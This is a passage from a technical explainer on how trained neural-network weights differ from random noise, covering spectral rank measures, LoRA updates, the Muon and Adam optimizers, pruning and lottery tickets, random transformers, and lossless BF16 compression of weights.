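$$\text{share of directions above }\nu=\frac{2\theta-\sin2\theta}{\pi},\qquad \text{their share of the squared norm}=\frac{4\theta-\sin4\theta}{2\pi}.$$

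In an $n\times n$ matrix of random noise, the top 10% of directions ($\theta\approx0.634$, $\nu\approx1.61$) hold 31% of the squared norm, so finding that share in a trained matrix is not evidence of learning. The effective rank of the noise matrix is about $0.8n$.

### Trained weights have full rank but a strong top

Trained weight matrices are usually not low-rank in the sense of exact rank. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) examined GPT2-small, whose attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, each with its own small matrices. Every one of these matrices had rank 64, the maximum. Their average effective rank was also fairly close to 64, though some heads had noticeably lower values, especially in their output matrices. A random 768-by-64 matrix would have an effective rank of about 63.

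Trained weights differ from noise much more in stable rank than in effective rank. Altaf averaged each measure over all the attention and MLP matrices of two small language models and expressed it as a fraction of the maximum rank. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effective rank was 0.85, compared with 0.93 for noise, and the stable rank was 0.18, compared with 0.44 for noise. For SmolLM2-360M, the effective rank was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for noise, and the stable rank was 0.14, compared with 0.35 for noise. The effective rank of the much larger Qwen3-8B was 0.86.

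Stable rank also depends on the kind of matrix. *Q-First* (2026) measured a released language model of width 1,024 and found a stable rank of 47.6 for the query and key matrices and roughly three times that for the value matrices. A random square matrix of that width would have a stable rank of about 256. In a model with the same architecture but very little training, the value matrices had a stable rank of 55.9, close to that of the query and key matrices. So stable rank can be far below the random level after a short run, and in this pair of models the value matrices had a much higher stable rank than the query and key matrices only in the one with more training.

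*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared pretrained models of several sizes and languages and found that effective rank declined in the late layers. The decline was steepest in the attention-output and down-projection matrices, even though the overall size of those matrices grew with depth.

The query and key matrices in *Q-First* have a stable rank of 47.6, but the model needs far more than 48 of their 1,024 directions. When *Q-First* cut these matrices to rank 48, the model needed 1.92 more bits to encode each byte of text, which is a very large loss. Cutting the value matrices to the same rank added 4.62 bits, and cutting the query and key matrices only to rank 512 still added 0.15. The losses come from the tail of the spectrum, because the trained query and key matrices concentrate more of their squared norm in the top directions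 than a random matrix does but also have fewer negligible directions. They need 918 directions to hold 99% of their squared norm, whereas a random square matrix of the same width would need only about 790, because many of its singular values are close to zero.

### Low-rank activations are a different matter

Researchers also often claim that activations, meaning a layer's inputs or outputs, have low rank. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measured the query, key and value activations of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found low stable ranks in every layer. This is weak evidence about the weights, because if a layer's inputs lie in 20 dimensions, multiplying them by any matrix, even a random one, gives outputs in at most 20 dimensions.

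Depth alone has a similar effect. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) points out that adding another Gaussian layer never raises effective rank and generally lowers it. Random matrix theory gives a stable rank of about $n/4$ for one $n \times n$ Gaussian matrix, $n/6.75$ for the product of two, and $n/9.5$ for the product of three. These figures don't apply directly to real networks, which also contain nonlinear functions and connections that skip layers. But attributing low-rank activations to learning still requires comparing them with the same network's activations before training.

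### Fine-tuning with a low-rank change

The third claim concerns the change that training makes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method of fine-tuning that forces this change to have low rank. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, set it out as

$$W=W_0+\tilde\alpha BA,$$

where $W_0$ is the pretrained $m$ by $n$ matrix, $B$ is $m$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $n$, and $\tilde\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The program freezes $W_0$, fills $A$ with random numbers and sets $B$ to zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Gradient descent then adjusts only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, that means learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

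Fine-tuning with a rank-8 change to a weight matrix sometimes works almost as well as full fine-tuning. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics problems, LoRA, which restricts weight changes to low rank, reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for full fine-tuning. The gap was wider on programming problems, where LoRA reached 27.9% and full fine-tuning 35.6%.

As Altaf notes, the idea behind LoRA goes back to a 2021 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that fine-tuning can work inside a small random subspace. Suppose a model has $D$ weights, collected in a list $\theta_0$. The experimenter draws a fixed random table $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns and sets

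$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz.$$

Training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $z$. The experimenter repeats the training with larger $d$ until the model reaches a chosen share, usually 90%, of the performance of full fine-tuning. The smallest $d$ that achieves this is the task's intrinsic dimension.

A small intrinsic dimension means that many different changes to the weights would solve the task, so even a small random selection of directions contains a good one. The change can still have high rank. With $d=1$, for example, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a multiple of one random matrix, which has rank 4,096 and a stable rank of about 1,024.

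### The rank of an unrestricted update

LoRA shows that a low-rank change to the weights can be enough, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning produces a low-rank change. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of data and measured the update, which is the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initializations of the model. The first three columns give fractions of the maximum rank.

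| Matrix | Directions above 1% of the largest | Effective rank | Stable rank | Top direction's share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.436 | 0.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Update from instructions | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
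| Update from scrambled Wikipedia | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.042 | 9.0% |

Each update has a few strong directions and a long tail that still holds most of the squared norm. The updates therefore look nearly full-rank and close to noise by the measure in the first column, but highly concentrated by stable rank. The same pattern appears in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, whose updates have stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

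However, concentration is a poor sign of useful learning. The most concentrated update came from training on text whose words Altaf had shuffled, which leaves little to learn beyond how common each word is. Altaf also trained a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, which is chance level. The stable ranks of their updates were almost the same, at 0.053 and 0.055. Even the difference between two unrelated checkpoints of the OLMo 2 model had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise, close to that of a real fine-tuning update.

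In another experiment, Altaf took the update that turns the Qwen3-0.6B base model into an assistant, kept its singular values and replaced its directions with random ones. Adding this randomized update to the base model reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the real update raised accuracy to 64.5% (with a different prompt format). The two updates have identical stable and effective ranks, so these measures don't capture what makes the real one useful, which must be in its directions.

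### Do different models share the same directions?

Updates to one model share some directions whatever the training data. Altaf's experiments measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of two Qwen updates, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 when the training data was of the same kind and 0.20 to 0.22 when it was not, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for random directions.

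In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of their data or initialization. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B. For each layer, they stacked the corresponding matrices from all the models, subtracted an average, and computed the directions along which the stack varied most. They then rebuilt each model using only its components along a few of these directions.

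Sixteen or fewer directions per layer accounted for most of the variation in the Mistral adapters. Vision transformers rebuilt from 16 directions scored 94.1%, compared with 94.4% for the originals. Five models not used to find the directions scored 87.8% when rebuilt, compared with 91.3% for their originals. Kaushik and colleagues also fixed the shared directions and trained only the coefficients of a vision transformer on a new task. This meant learning about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million, and the model scored 90.1% on a 100-category image test, compared with 92.8% for full training.

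Many of these models had a common starting point, which makes the result less surprising. For instance, all the Mistral adapters modify one base model. Networks trained separately from scratch are a stricter test, since their neurons could end up in any order. Kaushik and colleagues trained nine image classifiers this way on different datasets. A shared subspace gave 77.9% accuracy on tasks not used to find it, compared with 81.0% for the original networks.

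Kaushik and colleagues make two comparisons that serve as controls. Their plots include a reference line for models with independent subspaces, and they rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the leftover directions, which worked far worse. The second comparison is weak, because the leftover directions are defined as those along which the adapters vary least. A stronger control would apply the whole procedure to shuffled weights, or to updates trained on scrambled data. The vision result also needs explaining, because if the 16 directions lie in a layer's input or output space, as the published algorithm suggests, each rebuilt matrix has rank 17 at most. It would be remarkable for a classifier to lose almost no performance at that rank when the language model in *Q-First* already got worse at rank 512. Kaushik and colleagues present their theory as conditional and say that it does not prove universality.

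### How training lowers the rank

Ordinary training tends toward low rank in several ways. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of one column (the error at each output) and one row (the input), so it has rank 1. If most examples change the weights in similar directions, their steps add up to a large change in those directions.

Weight decay strengthens this. It is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

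$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, weight decay removes 0.01% of each weight per step. After 50,000 steps, less than 1% of the original random value remains, and the matrix consists almost entirely of accumulated gradients. *Manifold Projection* describes a theorem that stronger decay lowers stable rank. In deep networks without nonlinear functions, the effect is strong enough to reduce every weight matrix to rank 1.

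Weight decay exerts the same pressure wherever two matrices act only through their product, as query and key matrices do. The smallest total squared weight that can produce a given product is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values. A product with singular values 5 and 0 has the same squared norm as one with 4 and 3, but its singular values sum to 5 instead of 7, so weight decay favours the product that uses one direction.

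A network's weight matrices can move toward low rank without the network learning its task. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) found that stable rank fell as weight decay increased, even in networks that still misclassified many examples.

Gradient descent also learns large components before small ones. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, trained two small matrices so that their product would match a target with singular values 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. When the two factors are equal and aligned with the target, each singular value $s$ of the product follows

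$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2s(\sigma-s),$$

where $\sigma$ is its target. Starting from one millionth, the largest reaches half its target about ten times sooner than the smallest. A run that stops in between leaves a matrix of low effective rank, although the target has five directions.

### Muon and Adam

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can weaken or remove these tendencies. Most language models come from Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately according to the recent gradients for that weight. Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have used for models with up to a trillion parameters, works on whole matrices. It keeps a running sum of gradients $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values and $U$ and $V$ the directions, and applies

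$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top.$$

Dropping $\Sigma$ makes the step equally large in every direction that $M$ contains. In the factorization problem, all the singular values then grow at nearly the same rate, so those with the smallest targets reach them first. The effect also appears in LoRA fine-tuning of language models, where Kang and colleagues found that Muon kept the effective rank of rank-8 updates close to 8, while AdamW did so less consistently.

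Muon also leaves flatter spectra in full training runs. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model with ten random seeds and found higher effective rank under Muon throughout training. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) defines effective rank as $(\sum\sigma_i)^2/\sum\sigma_i^2$. In one run per optimizer of a 124-million-parameter model, the attention input projection had an effective rank of 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. A random matrix of width 768 would have an effective rank of at least 550 by the same definition, so both trained matrices were far from random.

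Wang and colleagues suggest that using more directions could help a model learn rare facts. If a matrix stores each fact as its own pair of input and output directions, gradients from common facts will dominate ordinary training, while Muon takes steps of similar size for common and rare facts. In their test on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, Muon and Adam did equally well on people who appeared often in the training data, but Muon did much better on those who appeared rarely.

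Beneventano and colleagues did not find this advantage on a small vision transformer that classified images. With the architecture and training budget matched, AdamW performed better, and it did not reduce the rank as it had on language. They think flat updates help when a task needs many directions at once and may be unnecessary or harmful when it needs few.

### Learning and the training recipe

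The data affects rank. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) compared the language model T5 with Chronos, a family of models that forecast numerical series. As the models got wider, the rank of the query matrix grew almost in proportion in T5, as it would in a random matrix, but stayed low in Chronos. Another experiment tested whether the inputs were responsible. It fixed the width at 512 and used input tables, which convert inputs into vectors, with ranks from 1 to 32. The ranks of the attention matrices rose with the rank of the table.

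Models that perform about equally well can have weight matrices that differ a good deal in rank. Qu and colleagues trained two 561-million-parameter language models, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. The Muon model's query, key and value matrices still had notably higher stable rank.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (Goyal and Ramkumar, 2026) separated rank from performance more directly. It modified Muon to equalize only those singular values of the step that were below a chosen threshold. With one threshold, the model kept Muon's high effective rank but ended with a loss of 3.41. AdamW, which lowered the rank sharply, reached 3.40, and full Muon reached 3.28. A flat spectrum therefore does not account for Muon's advantage. Wang and colleagues' results point the same way. Muon also flattened the query and key matrices, but using it on those alone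 improved the loss by only 0.03, out of a total gain of 0.36.

The gap between trained weights and noise is too large and too widespread to be explained by one training recipe, and the Chronos experiment links part of it to the structure of the data. But the optimizer, weight decay and length of training can all change the size of the gap without a matching change in what the network can do, and training on scrambled text can widen it. A low stable rank is therefore good evidence that a matrix is no longer a random draw from its initial distribution, but poor evidence of how much the network has learned or how simple its computation is.

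## Pruning and lottery tickets

Pruning sets individual weights to zero, whereas cutting the rank of a matrix removes whole directions. The fraction of weights that are zero is the network's sparsity. Engineers have pruned more than 90% of the weights from some trained image classifiers without losing accuracy. This does not by itself show that training concentrates what a network has learned in a few weights, because random weights also pass several of the usual pruning tests.

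### Magnitude pruning and rewinding

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. The program sorts the absolute values $|w|$, picks a threshold with the desired fraction below it, and builds a mask $m$ that is 0 for each weight to delete and 1 for the rest. The pruned network has weights $m\odot w$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each layer can have its own threshold, or the whole network can share one. A shared threshold suits deep networks, because their layers differ a lot in size and deleting the same fraction from each can turn a small layer into a bottleneck.

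Deleting most of the weights at once does a lot of damage, so researchers often alternate between pruning and training. Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding works like this:

1. Start from random weights $w_0$, train for $k$ steps, and save the weights $w_k$.
2. Train to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Return the other survivors to their saved values in $w_k$.
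5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough.

About 51% of the weights remain after three rounds, 21% after seven and 1% after twenty. The procedure produces a mask and a set of starting values, which together define a sparse network. If this network matches the full one when trained alone, it is a lottery ticket.

### The original lottery ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used $k=0$, which returns every surviving weight to its random initial value. Their smallest network had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Its accuracy peaked about 0.3 points above the full network's with 13.5% of the weights left, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%. Pruned versions of three small convolutional networks, trained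 on small colour photographs, outperformed the full networks until only about 2% of the weights remained.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting values. On the digits, the re-drawn networks became less accurate than the full network when about 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the lottery tickets. So the mask alone did not explain the tickets' success. The tickets' weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so the tickets did not succeed by starting close to their final values.

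The experiment worked less well on deeper networks. The pruned VGG-19, which started with 20 million weights, did no better than its re-drawn versions at its usual learning rate (the step size $\eta$). Frankle and Carbin found tickets in it only when they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps. For a version of ResNet-18, they found no setting that worked at the original learning rate.

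Later studies got around this by rewinding the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*, used rewinding on a transformer with 210 million weights that translates English into German. With 67% of the weights removed, it scored 28.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 29.2 for the full model. Rewinding helped, but pruning in many rounds helped more. In a smaller version of the model, sparse networks with random starting values also performed fairly well, partly because many of the weights in the embeddings (the tables that turn words into vectors) were unnecessary. When Yu and colleagues pruned only the other layers, the tickets declined slowly and the random networks got worse much faster.

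A ticket rewound to step $k$ has weights that have already learned something from training, so it is no longer a lucky part of a random draw. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) describes later work in which tickets rewound all the way to initialization were less accurate, and re-drawing their starting values did not lower their accuracy further. The first experiment's finding that the original random values matter therefore doesn't carry over to networks in general.

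### Pruning a language model once

Training a large language model twenty times over would be far too expensive. Most research has instead used one-shot methods, which prune a finished model without retraining it. The two standard ones, Wanda and SparseGPT, run a small sample of text through the model and record the inputs to each layer. Wanda scores each weight by

$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert,$$

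where $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies. It deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the rest alone. SparseGPT tries to keep each layer's outputs as they were. It looks for a mask $M$ and adjusted weights $\hat W$ that make

$$\lVert XW-X(M\odot\hat W)\rVert^2$$

small, so the weights it keeps can partly make up for those it deletes. Finding the best mask is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient algorithm solves every instance, and SparseGPT settles for an approximation.

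Removing half the weights this way makes the model considerably worse. *OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.84 to 9.64 after Wanda and 9.30 after SparseGPT. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, fell from 63.6% to 47.8% after Wanda and 51.3% after SparseGPT. The paper's own method, also called OPTIMA, takes a finished mask and computes the values of the remaining weights that best preserve each layer's outputs. It improved Wanda's perplexity to 9.37 but did not improve SparseGPT's. Adjusting the weights better within single layers therefore can't recover much of what the model lost.

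### Pruning with retraining

At higher sparsity, the results depend almost entirely on retraining. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-2-7B with and without retraining. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.47. Each retrained model in the table was retrained on 524 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Method | 70% sparse | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
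| Magnitude, no retraining | 44,000 | no valid result | 170,000 | no valid result |
| Wanda, no retraining | 69.9 | 9,313 | 14,000 | 640,000 |
| SparseGPT, no retraining | 26.0 | 1,514 | 5,619 | no valid result |
| Magnitude, then retraining | 7.72 | 13.18 | 20.52 | 50.40 |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| Gradual pruning during training | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

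Pruning LLaMA-2 to 95% sparsity with SparseGPT alone leaves it with a perplexity of 5,619. Guessing uniformly over its 32,000-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, but the pruned model has still lost nearly everything it learned. Gradual pruning with retraining brings the perplexity down to 13.48.

The gradual method, which Jang and colleagues call BEST, deletes weights in 50 small steps during the first half of the retraining. It scores each weight by estimating how much the loss would rise if that weight were set to zero. In a well-trained model the gradient is close to zero, so setting a weight $w$ to zero raises the loss by about $\tfrac12Hw^2$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. Calculating $H$ for billions of weights would take a lot of computation, so BEST instead uses the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already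 keeps. When Jang and colleagues used the same score but deleted 90% of the weights in one step before retraining, perplexity was 14.11, compared with 11.60 for the gradual method.

The amount of retraining also matters. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used only 67 million tokens. At 90% sparsity, Wanda followed by retraining gave a perplexity of 31.3 on LLaMA-2-7B. Jang and colleagues got 15.6 from the same combination with eight times as many tokens from a different collection of text. Randrianantenaina and colleagues' own gradual method reached 21.0.

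These figures make the sparse models look better than they are. For Qwen3-8B, gradual pruning to 70% sparsity raised perplexity only from 6.93 to 9.00, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87.6% to 28.1%. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 2.4%.

The high sparsity also doesn't show that the deleted weights were unnecessary. Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned 90% of LLaMA-2-70B's weights and got a perplexity of 11.7. The intact LLaMA-2-7B, which has about as many nonzero weights, does far better at 5.47. With a longer retraining run, Jang and colleagues got a pruned model to slightly outperform an intact one with about as many nonzero weights. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 25.2 after they removed 90.5% of its weights, compared with 27.6 for the intact OPT-125M. So pruning succeeds in good part because a much smaller network can do much of the same work.

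### How much pruning removes from noise

Pure noise also survives moderate pruning. For normally distributed weights, suppose the program deletes a fraction $s$ with the smallest absolute values, so that the threshold is $t$ standard deviations from zero. The share of the squared norm that it removes is

$$s-2t\,\varphi(t),\qquad \varphi(t)=\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Deleting the smaller half of the weights by magnitude puts the threshold at $t\approx0.674$ and removes about 7% of the squared norm. The share removed rises to 22% at 70% sparsity, 56% at 90% and 72% at 95%.

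If a layer's inputs are independent and equally variable, the relative squared error in its outputs equals this same share. Deleting the smaller half of a random layer's weights therefore leaves outputs that have a correlation of about 0.96 with the originals, compared with only 0.71 after deleting a random half. Any network that can tolerate errors of a few percent in its layers can lose its smaller weights, whether or not training pushed them toward zero. The fact that a trained network tolerates 50% magnitude pruning is thus not evidence of learned sparsity.

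The same calculation suggests why one-shot pruning fails at 90% sparsity. Every layer loses more than half its squared norm, and the errors build up from one layer to the next. The calculation doesn't explain the gap at 70% sparsity, where perplexity was 44,000 with magnitude pruning and 70 with Wanda. Wanda's score takes the size of the inputs into account, so the gap suggests that some inputs to a language model's layers vary much more than others. This structure is in the activations and can't be seen from the weights alone.

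### Masks that make random weights work

A mask can carry a lot of information by itself. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained very small networks to detect whether all four inputs were on in at least one of several groups. In a representative run, the trained network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest 25% of the trained weights in its hidden layer reduced accuracy to 72.5%. But when they applied the same mask to the layer's initial random weights, accuracy was 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% afterwards.

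In their explanation, some neurons happen to start close to a useful pattern, such as positive weights on all four inputs of a group, and the mask removes weights that interfere with those patterns. Retraining often rebuilt the same pattern in a different neuron, so the ticket preserved a set of workable starting patterns rather than one particular circuit.

The strong lottery ticket theorem says that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given target network, with no training at all. The proof relies on adding up random numbers. Suppose the target weight is 0.3 and the available random numbers are 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.81 and 0.47. None of them is very close to 0.3, but

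$$0.47+0.18-0.35=0.30.$$

A set of five numbers has 32 subsets, and a set of twenty has about a million. Each extra number doubles the count, so the smallest achievable error shrinks exponentially. The set of random numbers needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The same trick works for a network if two random layers stand in for each layer of the target. A signal that passes from an input through a hidden neuron to an output is multiplied by two random weights, $a$ and $b$. Pruning can leave each hidden neuron connected to a single input. The effective weight between an input and an output is then the sum of the products $ab$ over the paths chosen to be kept. ReLU blocks negative values, so the proof uses separate groups of paths for positive and negative inputs.

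*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) used this idea to prove that the random network needs to be wider than the target only by a logarithmic factor. For a target layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, and random weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a hidden layer of

$$n\ge C\,d_1\log\frac{2d_1d_2}{\varepsilon}$$

neurons is enough, where $C$ is a constant. A suitable mask then exists with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

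*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to attention, where the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. A random query matrix and a random key matrix already act as two consecutive layers, so pruning both can approximate the target's product without adding layers. The same is true of the value and attention-output matrices. The paper also proved a version for whole transformers, but only those without normalization layers, which rescale the activations and are standard in language models. In experiments on small synthetic examples, the error fell exponentially as the random model got wider.

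In these theorems, the information about the target is in the mask. Specifying a target weight to a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and the mask uses a similar number, one for each random candidate it keeps or removes. The same random network contains approximations to every target of the right size, useful or not, so the existence of a good subnetwork is not evidence that the random weights are special. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* also repeats an earlier remark that finding such a mask is NP-hard in the worst case, which leaves open how hard the search is for typical random networks.

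### Random transformers with trained embeddings

A transformer can also learn useful behaviour when its internal weights stay random and only its input and output layers are trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and MLP layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial values. They trained only the token and position embeddings and the final matrix that turns the last activations into predictions.

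At width 1,024, these random transformers scored 100% on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, recalling a value seen earlier in the input, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. A fully trained recurrent network of the same width scored only 53% on ten-digit addition. The random transformers needed to be wide to do well. At width 16, they scored only 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained transformer of that width scored 97.2%.

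The trained embeddings steer the activations into a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute something useful. A model with 1,024 dimensions has many more directions to choose from than one with 16. The approach works much worse when a task needs many directions at once. When Zhong and Andreas trained narrower models to memorize arbitrary pairings of numbers, the random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained one. Random transformers trained on simple children's stories wrote grammatical text that made little sense.

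These random layers would pass every test for noise in the preceding sections. Yet they take part in an organized computation, and some of their attention patterns resemble ones found in fully trained models. Zhong and Andreas conclude that inspecting weight matrices without looking at how the model behaves on real data may be fundamentally limited.

### Whether the exact positions matter

Random weights can tolerate moderate pruning, contain good subnetworks and support simple algorithms. Trained weights differ from random ones in how easily a simple rule, such as sorting by size, finds the weights that matter.

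Frankle and colleagues tested this with two controls on four image classifiers. One shuffled the mask within each layer, which keeps the number of deleted weights in every layer but changes their positions. The other kept the mask and re-drew the starting values. They applied both controls to masks that four methods chose before training, the simplest of which was magnitude pruning. SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, GraSP estimates how deleting the weight would affect later gradients, and SynFlow measures how much the weight contributes to paths through the network.

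All four methods usually beat random deletion, but neither control reduced their accuracy after training, and shuffling the masks sometimes improved it. For GraSP, even keeping the weights it ranked worst made no difference. The only useful information in these masks was how many weights to delete from each layer. Magnitude pruning gets that information from the initialization recipe, which gives different layers different variances. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same variance, magnitude pruning did no better than random deletion. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a consistent explanation: shuffling the masks or redrawing the weights barely changes the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer.

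By contrast, for masks chosen by magnitude after training, shuffling the mask and re-drawing the weights each lowered accuracy. Frankle and colleagues also applied the methods partway through training. The longer the network had trained, the better the masks from magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow became, and the more accuracy they lost under these controls. Since the methods were the same throughout, the change must have come from the weights.

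On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, randomly deleting weights before training preserved full accuracy only up to 20% sparsity. Magnitude pruning after training, followed by retraining, preserved it up to 93.1% sparsity on VGG-16 and 96.5% on ResNet-18.

The strong lottery ticket theorem limits this conclusion, because a wide random network also contains masks that shuffling would ruin. But finding such a mask requires a search aimed at a particular target, whereas in a trained network the sizes of the weights already indicate a good one.

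In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They then trained networks of the same pruned shape from random weights, either on those 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| What was removed | Pruned, then retrained | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
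|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights (Wanda) | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |
| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 8.44 | 10.47 | 8.59 |
| Whole layers | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |

With equal retraining data, the inherited weights helped in every case. When the random networks were trained on as much data as the whole pruning process had used, they outperformed the model that had lost whole layers but did slightly worse than the ones that had lost individual weights. The advantage of inherited weights also shrank with more severe pruning. For models that had lost whole layers or channels, it nearly disappeared at 81% pruning, even with equal retraining data.

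The choice of which weights to train matters much less when the others keep their pretrained values. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models by rewarding correct answers, but updated only a random 1% of the weights and froze the rest. They tried 20 random masks, which overlapped no more than chance predicts, and nearly all of them did at least as well as updating every weight. Performance dropped sharply only when they updated 0.01% of the weights or fewer. They think each step of this kind of training needs to move the model in only a few dozen directions, which almost any large random set of weights can approximate. Like the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning, this result is about the change fine-tuning has to make. The frozen 99% of the weights still held what the model had learned in pretraining.

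## Compressing trained weights

Lossless compression, which unlike pruning keeps every weight unchanged, shrinks the files of trained language models by about 30%. But a file of random starting weights shrinks by about as much, so the shrinkage alone doesn't show that trained weights are far from random. No compressor can shrink data that is random in the strictest sense, but the starting weights follow a bell curve, and a compressor can exploit the fact that some values are more common than others.

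### Lossless compression

Most language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent $e$, and seven bits give the mantissa, the digits after the binary point. Together they represent the value

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}}\times2^{\,e-127}\times1.\text{mantissa}.$$

The weight 0.15625, for example, equals $1.25\times2^{-3}$, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 124, and its mantissa represents the 0.25.

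If a field takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, then its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

is the smallest average number of bits in which any code can store it, when each value is coded separately. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured this for several recent language models. The sign and mantissa came close to their full one and seven bits, but the exponent had an entropy of only about 2.6 bits out of eight. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents ever occurred. Zhang and colleagues gave the common exponents short codes and left the other bits alone. This reduced Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, and its outputs stayed identical to the last bit.

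Gaussian noise behaves almost the same way. An exponent records which power-of-two interval a number falls in, and about 76% of draws from a standard normal distribution have absolute values in three of these intervals, between 1/4 and 2. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated that such draws, rounded to BF16, have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits and a total entropy of 10.464 bits, so an ideal code would save about 35%. Changing the scale of the noise mostly shifts all the exponents together, so layers with different starting variances compress about equally well.

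| Source of the numbers | Exponent entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.545 |
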